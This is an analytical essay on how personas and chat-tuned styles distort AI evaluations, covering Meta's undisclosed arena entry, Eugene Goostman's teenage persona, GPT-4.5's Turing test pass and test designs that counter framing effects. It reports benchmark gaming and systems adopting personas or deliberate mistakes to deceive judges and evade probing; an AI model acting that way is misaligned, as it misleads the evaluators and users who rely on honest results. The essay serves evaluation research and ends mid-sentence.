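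In its defence, Meta said it tries out many versions of its models. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the company told The Verge that this version was optimised for chat and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. heise online adds that LMArena hadn't specifically banned customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But readers weren't told that the score didn't apply to the model they could download.

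LMArena then tested the downloadable version and, according to AI News, changed its submission policies. That version ranked below older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which suggests that chat tuning had helped a good deal. The ranking doesn't show how much friendliness contributed, because the two versions' answers also differed in length and formatting and may have differed in accuracy.

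LMArena had objected that the public couldn't obtain Meta's entry and that Meta hadn't described it clearly enough. The same complaint wouldn't apply to an equally chatty model that anyone could download. According to *RSI Arena*, the site has shown the style-adjusted ranking by default since May 2025. It also separately ranks answers that use web search, because search results and citations change an answer's style.

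A direct contest between the two versions of Maverick might have exaggerated their differences further. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. They explain that when two models are nearly the same, people compare them on the few details that differ. For Maverick, those details could well have been the emojis. However, correcting for this effect barely changed the overall order of the leaderboard.

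### Added appeal or lowered standards?

The experimental Maverick had a chatty manner, but it didn't claim to be a child or a foreigner, and its users knew they were comparing machines. They may have voted for it because they liked its answers more, which is a legitimate reason when they are asked only which answer they prefer. Its success would show lowered standards only if users penalised its mistakes less than the same mistakes from a plainer model.

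To tell these apart, an experiment needs both warm and neutral answers, each with and without an error. The ratings below, out of 100, are invented to show two possible results.

| System | Correct answer | Answer with the error | Cost of the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Warm, if warmth only adds appeal | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Warm, if it also lowers standards | 80 | 65 | 15 |

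In the second row, warmth adds ten points whether the answer is right or wrong, and an error lowers the score by as much as before. In the third, people like the warm system more and also penalize its errors half as much. If a study tested only wrong answers, people would prefer the warm system in both cases, and researchers could easily mistake the ten points of appeal for forgiveness.

An arena could look for the same pattern by adding three terms to its rating formula, for warmth, errors, and errors in warm answers. The third term would measure how much less voters penalize errors when an answer is warm. If it were zero, an error would reduce the odds of winning by the same proportion in a warm answer as in a neutral one.

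A test of whether a persona lowers raters' standards needs versions with and without the persona that make the same errors, which is difficult to arrange. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2025), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven language models 162 personas and found accuracy gaps of up to 38.56 percentage points between the best and worst personas. The study had no human raters, but it shows why telling a model to "be playful" isn't enough. The playful version might make more mistakes or different ones, which could change its ratings even if raters' standards stayed the same.

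Researchers could avoid this by writing the answers themselves and changing only the tone. A fair comparison would put the same firm statement in both answers and add the warmth elsewhere, because "Maybe three?" commits the speaker to less than "A camel has three legs", and readers could reasonably mind it less.

Raters also have to know that a statement is wrong before they can excuse it. Someone who votes for an answer may simply believe its false claim about medieval taxation. After collecting the ratings, researchers could ask people to mark any errors they had noticed. If people noticed as many errors in the warm answers as in the others but penalised them less, that would be good evidence that they were making allowances. If they noticed fewer, the charm may have distracted them instead.

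In the PersonaChat and ConvAI2 experiments, and in those by See et al. and Ji et al., each system made its own mistakes, so the results can't show whether a persona makes raters more forgiving of the same mistake. The experiment with the travel chatbot described as a toddler came closer, but it didn't include a version that failed. In the experiments on foreign speakers, readers excused clumsy wording but not false statements. If arena users behave the same way, a persona might lead them to excuse an awkward sentence more readily than a wrong date.

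The votes that LMArena published in the Maverick dispute could provide a first check. Researchers could mark the factual errors in both models' answers and compare how much an error reduced Maverick's chance of winning with how much it reduced its rivals' chances. They would have to allow for the seriousness of each error and the length of each answer, and they still wouldn't know which errors the voters had noticed. But if errors hurt Maverick's chances as much as they hurt those of plainer models, appeal would explain its extra votes better than lower standards would.

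## Is choosing a forgiving persona cheating?

Turing's rules let a machine pose as a foreign child, so a programmer who gives it that persona isn't breaking them. The stronger objection is that passing the test with that persona shows less than people usually claim.

In its account of Murray Shanahan's objections to Eugene Goostman's win, Imperial College London takes the harsher view that the designers "bent the rules from the beginning". It reasons that making the character a 13-year-old Ukrainian allowed for limited communication ability. The charge can be set out as an argument:

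1. People take a pass in the Turing test as evidence that a system has some ability.
2. A forgiving persona lets a system pass with less of that ability.
3. So a pass with such a persona is poor evidence that the system has the ability.

This argument does not depend on the rules, since an entrant could obey all of them and still win in a way that shows very little.

### What Turing allowed

Turing's original game involved deception. The man pretending to be a woman might say that his hair is shingled (a short women's cut) and that the longest strands are about nine inches. The real woman can insist that she is the woman, but this won't help her because the man can say the same. Witnesses may also brag about their charms, strength or heroism, and the interrogator can't ask for a demonstration.

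The machine is allowed to deceive the interrogator too. Turing considers the objection that an interrogator could identify the machine by setting it sums, which it would answer too accurately. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". In his 1952 broadcast he said that the machine would be "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot takes these tricks to include posing as a foreigner with a limited grasp of the local culture and vocabulary, as Goostman did.

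Proudfoot still denies that Goostman passed, and so does her colleague Jack Copeland. Copeland accepts the tricks, but in HuffPost's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test* he objects to using Turing's forecast as a pass mark. In the 1952 broadcast, Turing expected it to take at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred.

The tricks Turing describes mostly hide a machine's strengths. A machine that gets a sum wrong on purpose could have got it right, and it must also choose a mistake that a person might make. Turing thought a fault in the machine would probably show up as an unsuitable choice of mistake. By contrast, when someone asked Goostman to add two fractions and it replied that it was only 13 and still at school, the persona was presumably hiding the program's inability to add them.

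One of Turing's sample answers does excuse a weakness. Asked for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the witness replies, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." But the same witness then attempts a sum and solves a chess problem, so the excuse covers only poetry, and the interrogator can still test other subjects.

Later in the paper, an interrogator asks a witness whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in its sonnet, and whether Mr Pickwick reminds it of Christmas. The witness answers sensibly each time. Turing compares this to a viva voce, an oral examination that can reveal whether someone understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Aaronson cites the exchange as evidence that Turing had in mind a far higher level of conversation than Goostman's. A character who can plead youth or poor English on any subject can avoid that kind of examination.

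Turing assumed that the machine's best strategy would be to give the answers a man would naturally give, and said he wouldn't investigate the theory of the game. He may not have considered how much a programmer could gain by choosing which man to imitate.

### Intelligence or humanlikeness?

Turing wanted his game to replace the question "Can machines think?" In an introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, Copeland argues that Turing was offering a criterion for thinking, not a definition. Passing is arguably enough to show that a machine thinks, but a thinking machine could fail because it seemed too unlike a person. On this reading, even one unthinking machine that passed because of its persona would refute the criterion.

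In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) accepts that a machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but thinks the test can detect only human intelligence. He imagines islanders who have never seen anything fly except seagulls. They agree to certify a machine as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and bats fail this test, and seagulls from other islands might too.

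French also assumes that the judge and the human witness share a culture, and that the machine tries to pass as a member of it. If the machine said "I don't speak English", the judge would rightly conclude that the other witness was the human. Goostman's persona would therefore have been a disadvantage in French's version of the test.

French's questions depend on this assumption. In one set, witnesses rate invented words from 0 to 10, such as "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal or "Flugly" as the name of a child's teddy bear. The judge has already asked other people the same questions, and picks as the human the witness whose ratings are closer to their average. French expected such questions to expose any computer of the foreseeable future. But a supposed Ukrainian boy could give strange ratings without arousing suspicion, unless the judge had also collected ratings from Ukrainian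 boys for comparison.

The charge looks weaker if the test measures humanlikeness. A 13-year-old from Odesa is as human as anyone, and Warwick and Shah defended Goostman's result on roughly these grounds. But the program still has to resemble a 13-year-old. Another article in The Conversation points out that a real 13-year-old could probably solve simple logic problems that Goostman couldn't. Goostman's refusal to try them looked like ordinary teenage stubbornness, so a judge who accepted it missed a way the program differed from a real teenager. The persona could thus help a program pass with less humanlikeness as well as less intelligence.

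### Does the test reward trickery?

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), the computer scientists Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern note that a machine needs a false identity to answer "How tall are you?" without being evasive. They would prefer a test that let a machine show it was thinking without pretending to be somebody. They also complain that people are "extremely forgiving" about what they accept as conversation. In transcripts from the Loebner Prize, they found puns, jokes and emotional outbursts, but hardly any direct answers.

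The complaint about false identities applies to every machine that tries to pass as human, since a middle-aged English accountant would be as false an identity as a boy from Odesa. The complaint that the persona makes judges more forgiving is more relevant here. A false identity can make a machine less evasive, because a machine with an invented height can answer a question about how tall it is, but Goostman's identity often gave it a reason not to answer.

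Levesque and colleagues proposed replacing the conversation with short reading questions. One example begins "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and asks what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. A program can't avoid the question by joking or changing the subject. But the test still needs a group of people to set the standard, and Levesque and colleagues chose adults whose first language is English. A 13-year-old learning English might get some of the questions wrong, and nobody would conclude that the child couldn't think.

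Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), worry more about what the test encourages researchers to build. To win, a machine has to hide its inhuman talents and keep track of the impression it makes. One Loebner winner sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human speed. They say this approach produces "an artificial con artist", and compare it to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. Their objection fits a modern language model playing an ignorant teenager better than it fits Goostman, which had few talents to hide.

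### In defence of the persona

Children and second-language speakers are intelligent and hold conversations all the time. A test that accepted only fluent adults would seem to set an arbitrary standard that many people couldn't meet.

Children are intelligent, but nobody concludes this from five minutes of dodged questions. Parents and teachers have seen children do homework, tell lies and argue about bedtime, whereas a Turing test judge has only the transcript. Examiners don't think a student is stupid for falling ill during a viva, but they can't award a pass for answers they never heard. Likewise, a judge can doubt what a machine's childlike persona proves without doubting that children are intelligent.

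Jones and Bergen point out in their defence that every system needs instructions of some kind, so a persona prompt shouldn't disqualify a model by itself. But instructions can make the task harder or easier. A model playing a professor of medieval history has to be ready for questions about medieval taxation, while one playing a teenager with few interests can say "idk".

A better defence is that imitating a particular kind of person takes ability. Hayes and Ford distinguish between having a trait and knowing about it. They cite research suggesting that American women use a wider range of colour words than men. A man who says "crimson" in the imitation game because he has read this shows that he knows how women talk. Similarly, a language model that plays a convincing 13-year-old shows that it knows something about 13-year-olds, even if it doesn't think like one.

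In Goostman's case, much of this knowledge belonged to the programmers, who had written most of the answers in advance. *Russian Bot First Ever to Pass Turing Test* (Eremenko, 2014) quotes one of them, Eugene Demchenko, as saying that the project had "more to do with art than science", and paraphrases him as saying that programs basically pass the test by cheating people.

A persona can reduce the ability a program needs by letting it reuse stored answers. Philosophers have long discussed an imaginary machine that passes the test without thinking because it stores a reply for every possible conversation. Copeland answers that this machine couldn't exist, because its table of replies would be astronomically large. But a program can manage with a much smaller table if its character can plausibly answer hundreds of different questions with "Could you rephrase your question?"

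### The reference-class problem

Every judge compares a witness with some group of people, which statisticians would call a reference class. The choice of group affects how much a pass shows.

Suppose a system is equally likely to have or lack the ability to follow an ordinary conversation, and it plays a three-party test against a real person of the kind it is imitating. The win rates in this table are invented. A system with the ability always wins half its games, because a perfect imitation should be as convincing as the real person.

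| Persona | Wins if it has the ability | Wins if it lacks it | Ratio | Chance that a winner has the ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult native speaker | 50% | 5% | 10 | 91% |
| 13-year-old second-language speaker | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 71% |
| Toddler hitting the keys | 50% | 45% | 1.1 | 53% |
| Person who never replies | 50% | 50% | 1 | 50% |

As judges expect less of the character, systems that lack the ability being tested win more often, so a win becomes weaker evidence of that ability. In the last row, Weizenbaum's joke about the silent patient, the machine's win is fair because it imitates a silent person perfectly, but it is no evidence of the ability.

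It is hard to say at what point between the adult and the silent witness a persona becomes too easy. French requires a shared culture, and Levesque and colleagues require native English-speaking adults. These standards are workable, but other testers could reasonably choose different ones.

Testers also can't simply rank personas by age or fluency. Goostman's persona, a Ukrainian boy, would be demanding in front of a judge from Odesa, who would expect him to chat easily in Ukrainian, or a maths teacher, who would expect him to add fractions. A taciturn adult might be very easy to imitate.

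Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether a program such as ELIZA fools judges depends on how suspicious they are and how much they know about machines. Judges can also make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical. Block thinks it would be silly to make intelligence depend on such things.

Block considers defining conversational intelligence without a judge, as the disposition to give sensible replies to anything that anyone might say. Under this definition, a persona couldn't help a program by steering a judge away from hard questions, because unasked questions would count too. But it could still affect which replies are sensible, since "I don't know, I'm only 13" is a sensible reply to many questions. Block supposes only for the sake of argument that someone could define "sensible" fairly, and argues that this definition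 of intelligence would fail even then.

### Stating who the system passed as

One compromise is to let entrants use any persona, but to treat a pass as evidence only of how that persona does with the same kind of judges in conversations of the same length.

Hayes and Ford describe a precedent from Colby, the creator of PARRY, who proposed variations on the imitation game in which the judge has to decide which witness is really a child, for example, or really an Englishman. A machine that won the first game would have shown that it could pass as a child, but not that it could also pass as an Englishman.

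French, like Hayes and Ford, complains that the Turing test has no degrees of success. Naming the persona would also partly answer this complaint, because researchers could report that a system passes as a young child but not as a teenager or an adult. The scale would be untidy, though, because a model that talks easily like an adult may struggle to reason like a small child.

#### The 13-year-old second-language speaker

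The 2014 records don't support even a narrow claim, such as that Goostman passed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian for five minutes. Only one of the ten judges who failed to identify the program had learned the boy's age. The organisers asked the hidden humans to be themselves, according to BBVA OpenMind, so the judges weren't comparing Goostman with a real 13-year-old Ukrainian.

A more accurate claim is that six of 30 judges, who had been warned to expect children and non-native speakers, called the program human after five minutes. This doesn't show that Goostman could have fooled a Ukrainian teacher, or passed as an adult with judges who hadn't been warned.

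#### The 19-year-old who gives little away

GPT-4.5's 73 per cent pass rate supports a stronger claim, because nobody had told the judges to hold the model to a teenager's standard, and they had to choose between it and an ordinary participant. The result is good evidence that GPT-4.5 could seem human to students and Prolific workers in a short chat.

Passing with a forgiving persona is much weaker evidence of intelligence. A pass is evidence of an ability only if systems without that ability would usually fail, and the persona of a 19-year-old who says little gives a judge few chances to find out what a system can't do. This doesn't mean GPT-4.5 passed because it lacked ability, since it had plenty of knowledge that it wasn't using.

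Some ability was probably still necessary, since the much smaller model in Rahimov and colleagues' three-party test usually failed to convince judges even with a persona. But its persona was different from the teenager Jones and Bergen used, so nobody knows how weak a model could be and still win with theirs.

The claim about GPT-4.5 is also limited to five-minute games, because the model didn't play in the 15-minute ones.

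A pass with many conditions can still be useful. The moderators of a student forum would want to know that a model can pass as a student in a short chat, whether or not it can think. Critics might say that such a pass has little value, since people care about the Turing test because of what it might show about thinking, and they may be right about Goostman.

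## How can a test be protected against persona framing?

Testers can measure the framing effect by keeping a speaker's words fixed and changing only what judges believe about the speaker. They can reduce it by comparing the machine with people who have the same persona, or by having judges score replies without knowing the persona. Longer conversations and AI judges mostly address the output effect, and the evidence for them is mixed.

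### The crossed design

In a crossed design, testers collect one set of a system's replies with a persona prompt and another set without it. They show each set to some readers with a label, such as "The speaker is a 13-year-old from Ukraine", and to other readers with no label. The table uses invented numbers for the share of readers who judge the speaker human.

| Replies | No label | Persona label |
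| --- | --- | --- |
| Produced without the persona | 30% | 40% |
| Produced with the persona | 45% | 65% |

The output effect is 45 − 30 = 15 points, because neither group of readers saw a label and only the replies differed. The framing effect is 40 − 30 = 10 points, because both groups read the same words. If the two effects simply added up, the last cell would be 55 per cent. It is 65, and the extra 10 points are the interaction:

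interaction = 65 − 45 − 40 + 30 = 10

The label adds 10 points to the plain replies and 20 to the persona replies, perhaps because the persona replies contain more mistakes that a child might make. Comparing only the 30 per cent cell with the 65 per cent cell would show a difference of 35 points, but not how much of it came from the label and how much from the replies.

Researchers could also average each effect over both rows or both columns, which gives an output effect of 20 points and a framing effect of 15. Either method is fine as long as the researchers say which one they used.

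Testers need to remove self-descriptions from unlabelled transcripts, because a reply such as "I'm only 13" gives readers the label anyway. Suppose half the readers of the unlabelled persona replies notice such a line and respond as they would to a label. The figure for that cell rises from 45 to 55 per cent, the output effect seems to be 25 points, and the interaction disappears. Testers should make the same cuts in the labelled version so that both groups read the same words.

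Some self-descriptions are hard to cut. When asked to add two fractions, Eugene Goostman dodged the question by saying it was only 13. Deleting that reply would hide the dodge, so it would be better to replace it with a refusal that doesn't mention age.

Readers can also guess a persona from the way it writes. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) reports that language models rated non-native writers of Japanese lower for competence and warmth, although nobody had told the models who the writers were. Testers could ask readers who saw no label how old they thought the speaker was and whether the speaker was a native speaker, once the test is over. If most of them describe a foreign teenager, the unlabelled cell still conveys the persona.

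Testers should randomly assign the labels that tell evaluators whether a human or an AI wrote a text. In *A moral Turing test*, people read justifications for moral and other choices and guessed whether a human or a language model had written each one. They agreed less with those they attributed to AI, whoever the real author was. But they guessed from the text itself, so they may have attributed some justifications to AI because they disliked them. Random labels rule this out because they don't depend on the text.

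The design needs a lot of readers. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effects in the invented example, a study would need about 160 verdicts per cell for the output effect, 350 for the framing effect and 725 for the interaction. Detecting the interaction would therefore take about 2,900 verdicts in all, nearly three times as many as in Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiments. To calculate sensitivity and the criterion as well, testers must also show readers human replies with and without the label.

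Organisers also can't learn the pass rate of a live test from a crossed design with transcripts, because reading a transcript is very different from asking the questions. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), some judges read finished conversations and others questioned a person and GPT-3.5 live. The readers recognised machines 47 per cent of the time, while the live judges were right every time. The live test may have been unusually easy, since GPT-3.5 sometimes gave itself away by saying it was an AI when it refused a question.

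Transcripts also don't show how the persona changes the questions judges ask. To measure this effect, testers could tell half the live judges about the persona before they start, then show all the conversations to new readers who aren't told about it. If the readers find the machine more human in the informed judges' conversations, those judges probably asked easier questions. The testers would have to remove questions that reveal the persona, such as "What's your favourite subject at school?", and would lose some of the evidence.

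### Matching the comparison

Organisers can give the human witness the same persona as the machine, so that judges don't lower their standards only for the machine. If both witnesses claim to be foreign 13-year-olds, a judge who excuses odd English in one will excuse it in the other, and still has to decide which one is more like a foreign 13-year-old.

Organisers could check whether the machine resembles the people it imitates by comparing it with real 13-year-olds who are learning English. Or they could coach adults to play the same role, to see whether a machine beats people only because someone has told it how to behave. Jones and Bergen's experiments left that question open. Repeating them with coached witnesses would be fairly easy, since the prompt already exists.

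Wellyanto and colleagues provide a model for such a test, because they compared a machine impersonator with a human one. In the version with only human players, they also gave everyone a reason to try by paying the judge and the real person $5 each if the judge chose correctly, and the impersonator $10 if not. Judges chose the real person over the machine in 13 of 20 rounds, which is too few to rule out guessing, so the study's design is more useful than its result.

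Choosing judges who know what the persona should be like also helps. Wellyanto and colleagues cite research in which machine imitations of a person failed to convince that person's acquaintances but did far better with strangers. A comparable judge for Eugene Goostman would be a teacher from Odesa.

Recruiting children requires parental consent and supervision, and finding enough of them takes time. Adults are easier to find but may be poor actors. In one version of the live test by Zhang and colleagues, the human witnesses tried to imitate a machine, and judges still identified the humans every time. An adult who plays a teenager unconvincingly could make the machine look better than it is. Even when the human witnesses match the machine's persona, a persona that is easy to imitate remains easy.

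#### Telling judges what to expect

The organisers of the 2014 contest warned judges that some humans might be children, but not that a machine might pretend to be one. A fairer briefing would tell judges how often humans and machines each make this claim, for example "5 in 100 human witnesses and 50 in 100 machines say they are foreign 13-year-olds." A judge who used these numbers in the earlier invented example would put the chance that the witness is human at 5 per cent instead of 33.

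It is unclear whether judges would use such figures. When Zhang and colleagues told judges that half of the answers came from humans, their accuracy didn't reliably change. Most judges had probably assumed this already, so the result is weak evidence of how they would use a more surprising rate. Asking judges to write down the chance that a machine would make the claim might help, since a similar exercise helped people consider less likely explanations in the experiment with children's drawings.

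It would be simpler for organisers to assign the persona to the same proportion of humans and machines. The claim to be 13 would then be no evidence of whether a participant was human, and judges who took it at face value wouldn't be making a mistake. Organisers would still need to tell judges about the arrangement, or suspicious judges might hold the claim against everyone who made it.

A judge who knows these rates is no longer like someone who meets a chatbot without warning. Organisers who want to know how easily a persona fools the public should therefore leave one group of judges unbriefed.

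### Questions the persona can't excuse

Judges can protect themselves by asking things that almost anyone with the claimed identity would know. Suppose 98 per cent of foreign 13-year-olds and 60 per cent of weak programs know how many legs a camel has. A wrong answer is then 20 times as likely from such a program as from such a child, so the persona doesn't excuse it. If the judge worries that a child might have misunderstood the English, the judge can ask in the persona's native language, such as Ukrainian.

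Winograd schemas, such as the question about the trophy that doesn't fit in the suitcase, test common sense. Their answers depend on one small word, so if a witness claims to be still learning the test's language, judges should pose them in a language it speaks well. Judges can also check whether the witness's answers are consistent, for instance by asking its age early on and its year of birth later.

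These questions would have exposed Eugene Goostman, but they won't expose a current language model. Current models can answer factual questions that any 13-year-old could answer, solve Winograd schemas about as well as people do, and keep a simple life story consistent in a short chat. If one says that a camel has three legs, the mistake is almost certainly part of its persona.

A persona can also include an excuse for inconsistency. According to an appendix in *Cultural Competence in Context*, the prompt that GPT-5.2 wrote for the Finnish test allowed the character to forget details, change its point of view slightly and contradict itself now and then. A judge therefore learns little from catching this character changing its mind about a film. Questions about things that people don't forget, such as whether they have children, are better.

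A judge testing a current model may learn more from questions that its persona shouldn't be able to answer. Zhang and colleagues note that technical terms from chemistry and physics are hard for most people but easy for a language model. A model playing someone who knows little can still say "idk", so these questions work only if the model slips out of character.

The evidence that better questions lead to better verdicts is mostly indirect. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, students asked more logic and maths questions than Prolific workers did and were harder to fool. However, the students did better than the workers with all but one kind of question, so they may have been better judges for some other reason.

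Organisers can stop judges from asking a supposed child easier questions by requiring them to ask every witness the same ones. But developers can prepare for a published list, and a real teenager may refuse to answer a quiz. A large, secret stock of questions, with time for the judge to follow up on the answers, would avoid most of these problems.

### Rubrics, blind raters and evasions

Testers who want to measure competence can replace general impressions with a fixed rubric. A rater asked "How good was this conversation?" can add "for a 13-year-old" without noticing. With a rubric, the rater might instead record whether each reply answers the question, gets its facts right and is consistent with what the speaker said earlier. The rater would then mark "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" as answering the question but factually wrong, whatever the speaker's age.

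A rubric should prevent the part of the framing effect that comes from raters shifting their standards, though the evidence for this is indirect. Readers in the experiments with Emma and Yuqi forgave a foreigner's clumsy wording but not her false statements, which suggests that raters should score language and facts separately. Otherwise, sympathy for a speaker's English could raise the score for facts.

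Even trained raters may disagree about how to apply a rubric. The two researchers behind the Finnish test at first classified 69 of the 178 rounds of questioning differently, although they had developed the categories together. They were classifying the judges' methods rather than the quality of replies, but deciding whether "It's a secret" answers a question may be no easier. A rubric for competence also doesn't measure humanlikeness, so it can't replace the verdict in a Turing test.

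Blind rating withholds the information a label would give a rater. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), an AI judge rated spoken-language systems' responses for helpfulness and three other qualities. It was given the user's question and the response, but not the user's accent or gender. Human raters can work the same way, and it would make sense to also hide from them whether the speaker is a machine.

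A blind rater may still react to the persona's style. In the Japanese study, models penalized non-native writing most for fluency and least for solidarity (roughly, how warm the writer seems). Before answers are scored for factual accuracy, testers could have an editor correct the grammar so that raters can't tell a foreigner's answer from a native speaker's. Raters judging humanlikeness would still need the original, because grammar is part of what they are supposed to consider.

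A persona can reduce a system's errors by getting it out of answering. Suppose a system gets 20 questions with its persona and the same 20 without it:

| Replies | Right | Wrong | Evaded | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Right, as a share of all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the persona | 8 | 10 | 2 | 56% | 40% |
| With the persona | 6 | 2 | 12 | 25% | 30% |

The persona cuts the error rate by more than half, but the system answers fewer questions correctly than before. Counting evasions separately reveals this and requires little beyond the raters' time. People also dodge questions, so testers should count the human witnesses' evasions too. An evasion rate of 60 per cent would count heavily against the system if real teenagers evade 10 per cent of questions, but not if they evade 55 per cent.

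Undecided verdicts also need their own column in the results. The Finnish researchers counted a verdict as undecided if the judge chose the lowest level of confidence, and scored it as neither right nor wrong. This is better than the 2014 rule on unsure judges, but a machine that stayed silent and left every judge undecided would still pass, because it would score zero, the score for chance. A test could prevent this by requiring a minimum share of decided verdicts.

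### More time and better judges

Personas remained convincing in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, even though a longer conversation should make it harder for a persona to get by on short, vague replies. Judges in those games who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. In the five-minute games, judges were more accurate against Llama when a game lasted longer, but less accurate against ELIZA. Judges could end those games early, so the ELIZA result may only mean that the judges who spotted it quickly did so.

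Studies of transcripts don't show a large benefit from longer conversations either. Zhang and colleagues found that readers became only slightly more accurate as conversations grew, even with the maximum length doubled from 24 messages to 48. Hager and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 judge dialogues of different lengths, and its accuracy ranged from 59 to 86 per cent without rising steadily with length.

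The best evidence for giving judges more time comes from another live test by Zhang and colleagues, which used a version of Llama with its safeguards disabled so that refusals wouldn't give it away. The 28 judges no longer got every verdict right, but their accuracy rose with the number of exchanges, up to the limit of eight. Most of the benefit may come early, when a second or third question can still test an answer to the first. After that, extra time costs money and may only make the judge fonder of the character.

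Training judges has helped little so far. Zhang and colleagues gave some judges practice trials with feedback after each one, and their accuracy in later trials rose slightly but not reliably. 33 AI experts did better than other people at recognising machines' answers, but not at recognising humans'. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better at judging.

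None of this training was about personas. Judges might learn more from seeing pairs of conversations in which a real teenager and a model playing one answer the same questions, because they could see which excuses machines use too often. Such training would go out of date as models changed, and organisers would have to check that it made judges more accurate and not just more suspicious of teenagers.

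### AI judges

A language model or a trained classifier can also judge a conversation. Zhang and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 1,916 human judges, 10 AI judges and 72,191 tests. The tests covered three language tasks, including conversation, and three visual tasks, such as naming the main colour in a picture.

For conversation, the AI judge was a simple classifier the researchers trained on examples from humans and machines. It saw one sentence at a time, while people read the whole exchange. The classifier did better because it mistook fewer machines for humans. It recognised 67 per cent of the machines, compared with 47 per cent for people. They recognised humans at almost the same rate, 65 per cent for the classifier and 66 per cent for people. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.83 for the classifier and 0.34 for people.

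Most of the classifier's lead over human judges came from having more training examples. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on only as many examples as the judges had seen in practice, the two did about equally well on conversations. The classifier did slightly worse than people when it had to recognise models that weren't in its training examples. A new persona could cause the same problem, since it might make a familiar model write in an unfamiliar way.

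Results from other studies vary widely. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested nine AI models on spoken dialogues. The models did much worse than people, and several classified nearly everything as human. The table compares these results with those of Zhang and colleagues and of Hager and colleagues.

| Study | What was judged | Accuracy of AI judges | Accuracy of people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Written conversations | 66% | 57% |
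| Hager and colleagues | Pairs of Turing test transcripts | 78% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 55% |
| *Human or Machine?* | Spoken dialogues | 45% on average, 63% for the best | 73% |

AI judges also did worse than people in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), where models and 17 people talked in groups and then tried to work out who was human. These studies used different models and kinds of conversation, so they don't show whether AI judges are generally better than people.

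#### Do personas sway AI judges?

In tests by Hager and colleagues, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 as judges fell by more than 35 points when the machine had a persona. The judges saw no label, so the drop shows how a persona's words affect an AI judge, but not how the judge would respond if the same words came from a different speaker.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives a formal standard for testing the framing effect. If x is an answer, s is the judge's score and T is a change that leaves the answer's content and logic intact, an unbiased judge should satisfy:

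E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

Here E is the average over many answers. T could be a line stating the author's social identity, such as "written by a 13-year-old". If adding the line changes the average score, the judge is biased. This standard suits judgments of factual accuracy, but a judge of humanlikeness may have good reason to expect different things from a child.

Researchers have designed similar experiments. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes a test in which an AI judge compares two answers labelled as written by, for instance, an expert, a human or an uneducated person. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), a user states a persona and answers a multiple-choice question, and the model judges whether the answer is correct. The researchers choose the answers in advance and include both correct and incorrect ones.

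The second design is especially useful for studying allowances because it includes both right and wrong answers. If the persona were a 13-year-old learning English, a model that accepted more of the child's wrong answers but no more of the right ones would be excusing errors. A model that accepted more of both might just be more agreeable with children.

AI judges can also be too harsh on a persona. The models in the Japanese study marked non-native writers down, and *MTalk-Bench* (2025) found that AI judges favoured longer responses even more than people did. An AI judge that rates quality might therefore give a terse foreign teenager too low a score. Asking it to explain the score may not reveal the bias. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5's explanations only partly matched the features that predicted its choices.

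A persona is less likely to affect the result of a detector based on statistical patterns in text, because the detector doesn't interpret the speaker as a person. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared four detectors and found that one, Pangram, almost never mislabeled human writing as AI or the reverse. It largely kept this accuracy on passages of under 50 words and on text that other software had altered to seem more human. But they tested written passages, and chat messages can be much shorter and less formal.

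Detectors and language models also made different mistakes in Hager and colleagues' tests, so using both as judges would cover more cases than using either alone. A test should still include human judges, because a detector can't show whether a persona fools people.

### Letting the model write its own persona

When researchers write a persona prompt, they contribute to the system's performance. If they try several prompts and keep the best, as Jones and Bergen did, the result also depends on how long they searched. To reduce the researchers' influence, *Cultural Competence in Context* proposes "model-generated role prompting," in which the model writes the prompt, as GPT-5.2 did for the Finnish test.

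The method makes the prompt's origin easy to document, and other researchers can use the same request in another language or with another model. They can then compare the models without wondering whether one had a better prompt writer. But the method does little about persona framing. GPT-5.2 still invented a character whose vague answers a judge could excuse as readily as if a researcher had written the part.

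The researchers also keep some control, because they word the request, choose the model and decide whether to add anything, as they did with the instruction on answer length. *Cultural Competence in Context* acknowledges that the method doesn't remove their influence. Its single test used only one generated prompt, and a second request might have produced a very different character. The test also didn't compare the generated prompt with one that people wrote.

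A stronger version would ask the model for perhaps 20 prompts and assign one at random to each game. The spread in pass rates across prompts would show how much the character matters. Researchers could also ask for prompts that give no age, background or excuse for ignorance, and compare the two sets. This would take many more games, but it would help separate the model's ability to seem human from the advantage of playing an undemanding character.

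### What a report should disclose

Anyone who publishes the result of a test with a persona should disclose:

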